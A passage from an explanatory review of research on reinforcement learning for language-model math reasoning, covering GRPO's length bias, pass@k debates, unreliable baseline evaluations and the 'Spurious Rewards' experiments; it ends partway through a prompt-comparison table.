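R1-Zero's answers were not reliably more accurate when they included reflection. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question on which the model had reflected at least once. On nearly half of these questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without. Reflection could still be useful, because a model may reflect mainly after making a mistake, which would lower the accuracy of reflective answers even if reflection corrected some of them. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that reflection may help during training by making the model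 try more approaches.

The Qwen2.5 models answered every question even without a prompt template, whereas DeepSeek-V3-Base mostly continued the text. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on questions joined to their answers. If so, a "base" Qwen2.5 model has already had something close to supervised fine-tuning, and a run that starts from it is only nominally zero RL.

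### Why GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

Part of the growth in answer length may come from the GRPO formula. Written out with its averages, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{m_{i,1}+m_{i,2}+\dots+m_{i,L_i}}{L_i},\qquad m_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where $L_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$ and $m_{i,t}$ is the clipped term for its token $t$. Dividing by $L_i$ causes the trouble, because it spreads each rollout's advantage over its tokens.

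In the earlier group of eight rollouts with two correct, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. That works out to −0.0058 per token if the answer is 100 tokens long, but only −0.00058 if it is 1,000, so the update discourages each token of the longer answer a tenth as much. Each token of a correct answer gets +0.0173 at 100 tokens and +0.00173 at 1,000. The formula therefore pushes a model towards short correct answers and long wrong ones.

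Liu and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation creates a second bias, giving extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If four of eight rollouts are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles every advantage. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples every advantage.

Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), drops both divisions:

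$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(\tilde m_{i,1}+\tilde m_{i,2}+\dots+\tilde m_{i,L_i}\big),\qquad \tilde A_i=r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

Here $\tilde m_{i,t}$ is the same clipped term with $\tilde A_i$ in place of $A_i$.

In the example, every token of a correct rollout now gets +0.75 and every token of a wrong one gets −0.25, whatever the length. The justification is the standard policy gradient, the formula for how expected reward changes with the model's parameters. It multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the reward minus a baseline, then sums over the tokens. Subtracting an average is harmless because a baseline that doesn't depend on the token leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Neither the answer's length nor the standard deviation appears in the derivation. In code, the change is to divide by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, instead of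 the actual length.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both ordinary GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Answers lengthened as the reward rose in both runs. After the reward levelled off, they kept lengthening with GRPO but largely stopped with Dr. GRPO. On the test questions, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers with similar accuracy. A variant of Llama-3.2-3B with extra mathematics pretraining showed the same pattern. A group that tracked only reward and answer length could therefore have mistaken GRPO's length bias for emerging reasoning.

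Other work supports the mechanism. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) derives the same bias and reports that training on both right and wrong answers gave longer outputs than training on right answers alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected formula to repeat an experiment on right and wrong answers and found the same performance trends, which is consistent with the correction changing length more than accuracy. By 2026 the fix was standard enough that *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommended it for models whose answers get longer without becoming more accurate.

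The PPO formula does not divide by answer length, but Liu and colleagues found that five popular open implementations do, including those of SimpleRL and Open-Reasoner-Zero. The growth in answer length in those two projects is therefore weaker evidence of better reasoning than it first appeared.

The bias can't explain all of the growth. Zeng and colleagues had removed the length term in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, and answers still got longer in nine of ten models. R1-Zero itself doesn't show an obvious sign of it either. According to Liu and colleagues' measurements on MATH, its correct answers were about 8.0 times as long as the base model's, and its wrong answers about 7.9 times. If the bias had dominated, the wrong answers should have grown more. (The comparison is rough, because the questions that R1-Zero still got wrong were harder ones.)

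The group also used Dr. GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The resulting model, Oat-Zero-7B, scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 correct answers out of 30, in a single run. Training took 27 hours on eight A100 chips, which comes to about $430 at $2 per GPU-hour.

### Pass@k and the dispute over new ability

A model that reflects no differently might still solve problems that its base model couldn't. To test this, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

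$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A problem that the model solves in 2% of samples has a 15% chance of at least one success in 8 samples and about a 92% chance in 128. In practice $p$ is unknown, so researchers draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate how often a random $k$ of them would include a success:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With one correct answer in ten samples, for example, pass@5 is 0.5.

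Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of samples and problem B in 2%. Its pass@1 is 16% and its pass@128 is about 96%. If training raises the success rate on A to 90% and reduces the rate on B to zero, pass@1 nearly triples to 45%, while pass@128 falls to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern in several families of models. They tested four models released by Zeng and colleagues (three based on Qwen2.5 and one on Llama), Oat-Zero-7B, and a 32B model trained with DAPO. The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small. As k rose to the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva Math, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model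 solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

Lucky guesses are a serious problem for these AIME figures. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per question would have a 64% chance of hitting each answer at least once, and would solve about 19 of 30 questions on average. Memorized answers would also count as solved, a possibility that later work on contaminated test questions examined.

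Yue and colleagues knew about the guessing problem, so they read the reasoning for the hardest questions by hand. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 questions and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed questions that seemed easy to guess, the base model had one for five of six (not counting an ambiguous case) and the trained model for four of six. These samples are very small, and the reading may have been lenient. One of the two "correct" solutions they print in full, about the 900 residents of a town, contains two arithmetic errors of 100 that cancel out.

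Their programming results show the same pattern and are more reliable, because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests. They list results for about 50 LiveCodeBench problems. The model solved 23 of these before reinforcement learning and 20 after, including one it had not solved before.

They also followed a single GRPO run from Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others. The results, in percent, show how the losses built up:

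| Training step | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

By step 150, pass@1 on new problems had more than doubled, while pass@256 had fallen by less than 1 point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the new ones, and pass@256 on the new ones fell by more than 4. The model seems to have trained too long on too few problems. The abstract's broader claim, that base models do better whenever k is large, doesn't quite fit the group's own data. In their comparison of six algorithms, all six trained models slightly beat the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256.

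By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7B model stayed well above its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tried. They conclude that training on R1's answers gave the distilled model reasoning patterns that the base model lacked.

Zeng and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning a month earlier. On AIME and AMC questions combined, their trained Mistral-Small-24B beat its base model by 13 to 30 points at every k up to 128. They call this strong evidence that training does more than rerank answers the model could already give. Yue and colleagues didn't test that model, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Mistral-Small-24B also began with almost no checking, so it may have had more to gain than Qwen2.5.

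The prompt format may explain some or all of the gap. Zeng and colleagues prompted Mistral-Small-24B in the chat format of Qwen's models, which the base model may have handled badly. A base model that often fails to produce a readable answer will have a low pass@k even if it can do the mathematics. Someone would need to test the base model with several prompts to know how much of the gap is real.

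Others blamed short training. The best-known example is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 project. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, summarizes the argument that with unfamiliar tasks and enough training time, a model can discover new solutions, which further training then reinforces. The survey also gives the strongest theoretical objection, which is that these methods have nothing to reinforce if the base model never produces a correct answer to a problem. That objection is sound for one problem in isolation, but practice on other problems can raise the chance of a first correct answer above almost zero, and the model can then learn from the reward.

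Later evidence partly supports both sides. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that more questions lost all their verified successes after training than gained a first one. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 samples became solvable, but losses on other problems offset more of these gains as training went on. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both of their benchmarks. Updates on problems that the model already solved more often could lower pass@256.

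The losses seem to fall mostly on problems that the base model rarely solves, a pattern that *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found over three repeated runs. With only a few rollouts per problem, a rare correct method may not appear in the sample, and training then strengthens whatever else the model does. The paper's remedy is to keep the model close to its original behaviour on those problems and train normally on the rest.

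Studies of what changes inside the model mostly support the view that training elicits abilities the base model already had. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that training follows a nearly straight line, and concludes that training mainly amplifies reasoning established in its earliest stages. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Both papers describe current methods, so neither rules out that a different kind of training would do more.

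As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that ordinary RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve, and that long runs tend to lose some of the rare successes. Training that concentrates on hard problems can also let the model solve new ones. Whether that counts as new ability depends partly on k, the number of samples drawn per problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 samples on average will still fail in all of 256 samples about 77% of the time, so a problem that seems newly solved may be one the model could already solve, but too rarely for the test to detect.

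## April to July 2025: understated baselines, prompt effects and statistical noise

Both sides of the argument about new ability relied on test scores, and by April 2025 some researchers doubted those scores. A score can rise by luck or because the first test understated what the model could do.

A model that can solve 70 of 100 problems would score only 49% if, on 21 of those 70, it put its answer where the checking program couldn't find it or kept writing until it reached the length limit. If training fixes 20 of these failures, the score rises to 69%, but the model still solves the same 70 problems. Training is well suited to fixing such failures because many groups use the same program to assign rewards and score the test, so the model gets no reward until it writes answers that the program can read.

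### Noise on a 30-question test

If a model's true success rate is $p$, its score on $n$ questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

A model at 30% on AIME's 30 questions therefore has a standard error of about 8.4 points on a single run. If two such models each take the test once, the standard error of the difference is about 11.8 points, and only a gap of about 23 points would pass the usual 5% test of significance. SimpleRL's rise on AIME 2024, from 16.7% to 33.3%, falls short of that. (The calculation is somewhat too strict, because both models answered the same questions, and an easy set helps both.)

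In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random number generator's seed. They report that each model's scores varied between runs, with standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, since random sampling on 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation much above 9.

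Their more careful ten-run averages give DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The formula gives 8.3 points for such a score because it also includes the variation from which 30 questions happen to be in the contest. Averaging ten runs cuts the 4.8 to about 1.5, but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions. A group that tests ten equally good snapshots of this model once each and reports the best score should expect to gain about 7 points from luck alone.

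Scores varied with sampling settings as well as seeds. At temperature 0, a model always picks its most probable next token, and at 1 it samples from its unadjusted probabilities. Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 changed scores by up to 15 points. Varying top-p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, changed them by up to 8.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computer clusters. AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for one 1.5B model and 6 points for a 7B model, even after averaging over several seeds. Tiny rounding differences between chips can change one token, which may then change everything the model writes afterwards. Two evaluation packages both gave 26.6% for one model, but gave 22.2% and 17.7% for another. These scores are averages of three runs, so the 4.5-point gap could easily be chance.

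### Which gains survived

The group then re-tested published models with one software package and one type of chip, after tuning the sampling settings for each model. They ran AIME ten times and the larger tests three times. These are some of the results, in percent, for models trained from two Qwen2.5 bases. LIMR is another project that used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
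|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 | 17.3 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo version | 22.7 | 10.7 | 76.9 | 30.1 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 | 34.9 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 | 34.4 |
| Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 | 25.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo version | 14.0 | 4.3 | 77.9 | 33.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 | 31.6 |
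| Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 | 34.9 |

Reinforcement learning raised MATH-500 scores by 12 to 19 points, far more than the noise on a test of that size. Results on AIME were less favorable. Oat-Zero-7B, which had scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 in its creators' single run, averaged 28.0% over ten runs.

None of the three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained more than 2 points on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting by reinforcement learning. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself scored 20.7% on AIME 2024 and 8.7% on AIME 2025 before any reinforcement learning, so it can't have caused that drop. The 2025 exam may have been harder, or the pretraining data may have included the 2024 questions.

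Open-Reasoner-Zero is the best evidence of a real gain. Its score rose from 0% to 15.7% on AIME 2025, a contest held after Alibaba released the base model. The group writes that its model beat Alibaba's instruction-tuned model on every benchmark, but by its own figures the model was about 3 points behind on Minerva Math.

Gains were much harder to confirm when training started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model instead of a base model. The Open-RS team had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the re-test, its three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the starting model. The group accepts only DeepScaleR as a robust improvement, with scores rising from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025.

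That verdict is a little harsh. One of the group's main charts compares the gains with the spread of single runs, although an average of ten runs is about three times as precise. The group counts the 6-point gain of a model called STILL-3 on AIME 2024 as not significant, but the gain is about 2.6 standard errors once the averaging is taken into account. On AIME 2025, however, the gain is less than 2 points, so the group may be right to discount it.

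They also looked for a loss of variety, which would lower pass@k, and found no consistent loss for k up to 10. This doesn't conflict with the results of Yue and colleagues, in which base models overtook the trained ones only at tens or hundreds of samples.

### One model with many starting scores

Averaging more runs doesn't help if the model's score before RL training was measured under bad conditions. The clearest example is Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. SimpleRL reported a starting score of 52.4% in January 2025, and the same group reported 63.6% two months later in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. Hochlehnert and colleagues got 64.3%, while *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from 49.4%. With 500 questions the standard error is about 2 points, so chance can't explain the 15-point gap between the lowest and highest scores.

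Alibaba's own technical report gives 55.4%, but that figure is for the full MATH test set with four worked examples in the prompt, so it doesn't settle the matter.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, traced most of the disagreement to the chat template. This is the set of markers that an assistant model expects around its standing instructions, the user's question and its own reply. Base models have had little or no training on these markers. The group tested each model with and without its official template. In each case they took one greedy answer (the most probable token at every step) and, separately, the average of 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Every answer could run to 4,096 tokens. The MATH-500 scores, in percent, were:

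| Model | No template, greedy | No template, average of 16 | Template, greedy | Template, average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2 | 68.5 | 50.6 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6 | 81.8 | 82.2 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8 | 74.9 | 72.2 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6 | 39.6 | 38.8 | 38.2 |

The template lowered the scores of the two Qwen base models by 20 to 28 points and those of the two instruction-tuned Qwen models by less than 2. This fits the earlier finding by Liu and colleagues that Qwen2.5 base models readily answer questions without any template. Switching between greedy and sampled answers never changed scores by more than about 4 points.

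So Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the template starts at about 50%, and training can add some 20 points just by adapting the model to the markers. Wu and colleagues conclude that the apparent gains largely return the model to its greedy score without the template. They take this as a sign that the model recalls memorized answers, which they tested separately. But the template comparison alone can't show memorization, since unfamiliar markers could also disrupt actual reasoning.

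Leaving out the template can affect some models' scores. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has no official template, scored 1.6% when the group gave it only the question. Zeng and colleagues had measured 13.6% for the same model using their own prompt.

### Seven papers with doubtful baselines

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, published in mid-2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared papers with Alibaba's official figures and those from *A Sober Look*. They argue that most of the seven papers understated what the model could do before training, and that in quite a few cases the trained model scored below a properly tested untrained one. Prabhu is also an author of *A Sober Look*, so the criticism isn't fully independent.

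Their first case was *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a correct reward and with several poor ones, including one decided by a coin flip. They reported gains over a starting score of 49.4%. The table below adds those gains to 49.4% to get the final scores, then recalculates the gains from two other starting scores for the same model.

| Reward | Final MATH-500 score | Gain over 49.4 (reported) | Gain over 64.3 (Hochlehnert) | Gain over 72.2 (Wu, no template) |
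|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 | 6.3 |
| Majority answer of the untrained model | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 | 4.3 |
| Chosen wrong answer | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Coin flip | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 | −1.4 |
| Answer in a box, right or wrong | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 | −9.0 |

Graphcore Research's review of the *Spurious Rewards* paper made a similar correction to slightly different early figures. It estimated gains of about 15 points from rewarding correct answers, 10 from rewarding wrong ones, 5 from random rewards and none from the format reward.

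For the other six papers, a second-hand summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, gives the suspected faults but few numbers, so the details need some caution. Two of the cases concern the form of the question or answer:

- *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* rewarded a model for its own confidence. The untrained model often missed the required answer format on GSM8K. With the usual boxed format, it scored higher than the trained model had.
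- *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* also used the model's certainty as its reward. It tested the untrained model without worked examples, and the trained model didn't beat the official score that Alibaba had obtained with them.

Three other cases concern temperature. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* reported that training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. Baobao Algorithm Notes says the gain was inflated because the temperature was too low for the untrained model and the two tests differed. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the untrained model, which would reduce the gain from about 38 points to 22. The summary also criticizes *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* and *VeriFree* for using too low a temperature. *VeriFree* tested at a temperature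 of 0, although Alibaba advises against this for Qwen3.

Low temperature doesn't always reduce scores, though. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher with greedy decoding than with sampling. In the last case, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reports starting scores well below those that others obtained, and the summary contains only guesses about the cause.

### What the corrections leave standing

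Chandak and colleagues didn't re-test the trained models. They compared scores from different test conditions, and they concede that it isn't fully fair to compare a trained model tested without worked examples to an untrained one tested with them. If better conditions had also raised the trained model's score by the same 15 points, the reported gain would have been correct. Such an increase is unlikely for the run with correct rewards, because it would put the trained model above 93% on MATH-500, while Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version gets about 83%. It is harder to rule out for the weaker rewards. The critics asked future authors to release their trained models and each individual answer so that others could check the results.

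*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, which the Spurious Rewards team published in June 2025 with links to the models, is the nearest thing to a reply. It confirms that the starting score is unstable. Adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." raised untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points. Meaningless placeholder text raised it by 19.4 points, to about 69%, which was higher than with the prompts from *SimpleRL-Zoo* and *A Sober Look*. The team nevertheless maintain that their training results hold across several prompts, and the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* still reports gains of 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones.

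The re-tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues are better evidence about whether training does anything, because they used the same procedure for trained and untrained models. Models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards still gained 12 to 15 points on MATH-500 and 13 to 18 on Minerva Math. Some of this may still be recovery from a poor prompt, since the untrained model reached 72.2% on MATH-500 in tests by Wu and colleagues. The Minerva gains are harder to explain that way, because the untrained model scored only 14.7% without the template and the trained models reached 30 to 35%, although the two research groups marked answers differently.

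A low baseline also can't explain why different rewards gave different results in *Spurious Rewards*, because every run started from the same model, which scored 49.4%. Training with correct rewards finished almost 8 points higher than training with random rewards. A poor prompt leaves room for a 21-point rise, but it doesn't explain how random rewards could produce one.

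## May and June 2025: training on random and wrong rewards

Before anyone tried random rewards, other groups had raised the scores of Qwen2.5-Math models with very little correct feedback. One group trained on a single problem. Another developed TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), in which the model answers each test question many times and its most common answer is used as the answer key. Others rewarded a model for its own confidence, or for giving answers that agree in meaning. Rewarding agreement makes some sense, because a model's most common answer is usually right more often than a single answer. Still, Shao, Li and colleagues wondered where the training signal in such runs came from, and how bad a reward could be before the gains stopped.

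### Six ways to reward one model

For *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on the DeepScaleR questions. In each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 questions, and the training used these 1,024 answers for eight updates. They set the clipping limit ε to 0.2 and applied no penalty for drifting from the original model. One run took about 24 hours on eight A100 chips, or about $380 at $2 per GPU-hour.

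Every answer earned either 1 or 0. The team varied the condition for earning the 1:

- correct answer: the answer matches the key
- majority answer: it matches the most common of 64 answers that the model gave to the question before training
- wrong answer: it matches a majority answer that the key shows to be wrong
- format: it has something in a box, right or wrong
- random: a simulated coin comes up heads

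The wrong-answer run could use only questions on which the untrained model's majority answer was wrong, so its training questions differed from those in the other runs and were presumably harder. A sixth run repeated the earlier work of training on a single problem with its correct answer.

All six runs raised the MATH-500 score, which started at 49.4%. The final gains are averages over ten training steps, while the gains at step 150 come from the team's breakdown of individual answers. Both are in percentage points:

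| Reward | Gain at step 150 | Gain at step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Majority answer | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| One problem, correct answer | not given | 26.0 |
| Wrong answer | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Random | 15.6 | 21.4 |
| Format | 22.0 | 13.8 |

The first four rows of the table are close together, and three of them had hardly changed since step 150. In the last two rows, format was 6 points ahead of random at the halfway mark and almost 8 behind at the end, so any ranking of these two rewards depends on when the run stops. This may also be why the early figures for them disagree. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects post by co-author Nathan Lambert, gives the gains in the first release, on 27 May 2025, as 19.8 for format and 15.8 for random. Chandak and colleagues quote 16.4 and 21.4 from another early version.

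Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding 70%, 30% and 0.1% of answers at random instead of 50%. The score rose by 15 to 20 points each time, though at different speeds. At 0.1%, only about one of the 1,024 answers in a step is rewarded, so almost none of the groups affect the update. When they rewarded no answers, the model didn't change.

Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding wrong answers can still reinforce mostly sound reasoning, because many of the wrong labels are close to the right answer. The answer-reading program must also be able to read an answer before it can match any label, so this reward partly works as a format reward. In their slides, they add that a few of the "wrong" labels were variants of the correct answer that the program had mishandled.

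None of this applies to the random reward, which Lambert points out is the only one that doesn't depend on what the model wrote. The team suspected that the gains from it were a side effect of GRPO's clipping rule, which tends to strengthen whatever the model already does most often.

### Harder tests and other models

The paper's text lists AMC gains identical to the MATH-500 gains, which is almost certainly a copying error, but the team says that every reward also improved AMC scores. On AIME 2024, averaged over eight attempts at each question, the correct reward added 15.3 points, the format reward 10.3, and the wrong and random rewards 10.2 each.

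On AIME 2025, training with rewards other than the one for correct answers changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Shao and colleagues report that rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage on this exam. That result calls for some caution, because other models trained from the same base had gained little on AIME 2025 when Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested them. Shao and colleagues speculate that the 2025 questions are further from what Qwen learned in pretraining, so there was less for a bad reward to bring out. Contaminated pretraining data could produce the same pattern.

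The team repeated the training with the five main rewards on nine more models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also gained from all of them, but random rewards took over 100 steps to help and added only 4.9 points on AMC. Qwen2.5-7B, the general model, started at 41.6% on MATH-500 and gained between 13.2 and 34.4 points, depending on the reward. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained from every reward except the random one.

Outside the Qwen family, correct rewards produced different results from useless ones. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0% and gained 15.5 points with rewards based on correct answers, while no other reward added more than 0.4. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% and gained about 7 points from the more informative rewards, but lost 11.5 in its worst run.

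Models that had already been through reinforcement learning gained little from more of it. Scores for Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B barely changed under any reward, including the correct one.

Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL and the one-problem method on ten models. Both worked well on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, didn't improve the others. For TTRL they used the original code and settings but didn't tune the settings for each model. The one-problem test was less fair. They left out a term in the original objective that encourages variety, and they used the same problem for every model, even though the method's inventors had said that different models may need different problems. With these changes Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8%, compared with 71.2% for the inventors' released model. So a failure on Llama or OLMo in this test may be due as much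 to the settings as to the method.

### Code that nobody runs

To find out what set Qwen2.5-Math apart, Shao and colleagues read its answers from before the training. In 65% of its MATH-500 answers, the model wrote a Python program and predicted its output, with no means of running it. They call this code reasoning.

One problem is to find the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3). The model wrote a short program for the distance formula and then the output 10.816653826391969, which is correct to the last digit. It then simplified the exact answer to 3√13. Lambert reports that o3, a much stronger OpenAI model of the time, got about eight decimal places right without running code, and that a 32B OLMo model made an error at the fourth.

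Whether the model writes code depends on how a question is worded. When asked to convert 999 to base six, it wrote a program and predicted that the output would be 4323 (the correct answer is 4343). It wrote almost the same program for 1,000 and predicted the output correctly. But when the team described someone who wants to count 999 objects using only the digits 0 to 5, the model reasoned in ordinary language and found 4343. Shao and colleagues conjecture that its pretraining data contained many questions in the usual textbook wording with solutions that used code.

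The Qwen2.5-Math models were more often correct when their answers included code, while two other models were more often wrong. The table shows MATH-500 results, in percent, before any reinforcement learning. For the last column, the team forced the model to begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Score | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Score with the Python sentence |
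|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 | 22.2 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4 | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 18.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0 | 0 | – | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 0 | – | 36.8 | 15.2 |

(The paper gives the first model's accuracy without code as 28.0% in one place and 35.0% in another. Only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score.)

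During training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to use code in more of its answers. With most of the rewards, code appeared in about 90% of answers within 15 steps. With random rewards, the share rose more slowly, to 95.6%, and accuracy rose with it. With correct rewards, the share rose at first but fell to less than half by step 150. SimpleRL's creators had also seen this model stop using code when the reward was correct. The model was getting much better at solving problems in words. On the 103 problems where it used no code before or after training, its accuracy rose from 28% to 88%.

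The switch from words to code may explain much of the gain in the random-reward run. The team's breakdown shows that by step 150 the model had made this switch on 142 of the 500 test problems. Its accuracy on those problems rose from 24% to 69%, or 64 more problems solved, while the net gain over the whole test was 78 problems. On the 268 problems where the model had used code all along, it did slightly worse than before.

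That suggests the switch is most of the explanation, but the 142 answers without code may have failed for reasons other than the lack of code. The scoring program couldn't read 21% of the untrained model's answers. The team also noticed that Qwen2.5-Math tends to repeat itself, and that answers with code often don't. Answers with code may do well partly because they finish.

### Turning the habit on and off

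Shao and colleagues tried several interventions to test whether this correlation was causal. The Python sentence helped both Qwen2.5-Math models and hurt most of the others. The researchers also trained models with a reward for any answer containing the word "python". Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing code in over 99% of its answers after 20 steps, and it gained at least as much as it had from the sentence. Models outside the Qwen2.5-Math branch improved little.

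The result for Qwen2.5-7B fits less well. The model already used code in 92% of its answers, with an accuracy of 39.9%. If the Python sentence had only made it use code in the remaining 8%, the score should have stayed near 40%, but it fell to 22.2%. The sentence must have affected the model in some other way, so its effect doesn't isolate the benefit of using code.

Next, the team suppressed the habit by rewarding an answer only if it met the original condition and contained no Python. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the format reward then stopped working, which is good evidence that its gains had come from code. The wrong-answer reward worked just as well as before on MATH-500 and somewhat less well on AMC and AIME, and the correct-answer reward still produced gains. For OLMo2-7B-SFT, which is bad at code, the format and wrong-answer rewards had originally lowered the score, but with Python banned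 they raised it by 8.9 and 5.5 points.

The paper reports no such test for random rewards, and it would be hard to design one. A coin-flip reward given only to answers without code would no longer be random, because it would train the model to avoid code.

A reward that doesn't check answers can also bring out habits other than using code. The team gave a reward of 1 to every answer in which no string of text occurred more than ten times. This also raised the Qwen2.5-Math scores on MATH-500 and AMC, but did little or nothing for other models.

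*Mirage or Method?* (2025), by another group, also suggests that code is only part of the explanation. It describes two types of task on which a Llama model gained from spurious rewards, although it hardly ever wrote code on them before or after training. On logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B used code less often after training with correct rewards, while format and random rewards did not significantly change how often it did.

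### Latin filler as a prompt

If a model already has an ability, a prompt might bring it out as well as training does. Shao and colleagues tried five prompts on Qwen2.5-Math-7B without further training. In one, the question came after "Lorem ipsum", the mock Latin designers use as placeholder text.

| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's default | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8 | 72.1 |
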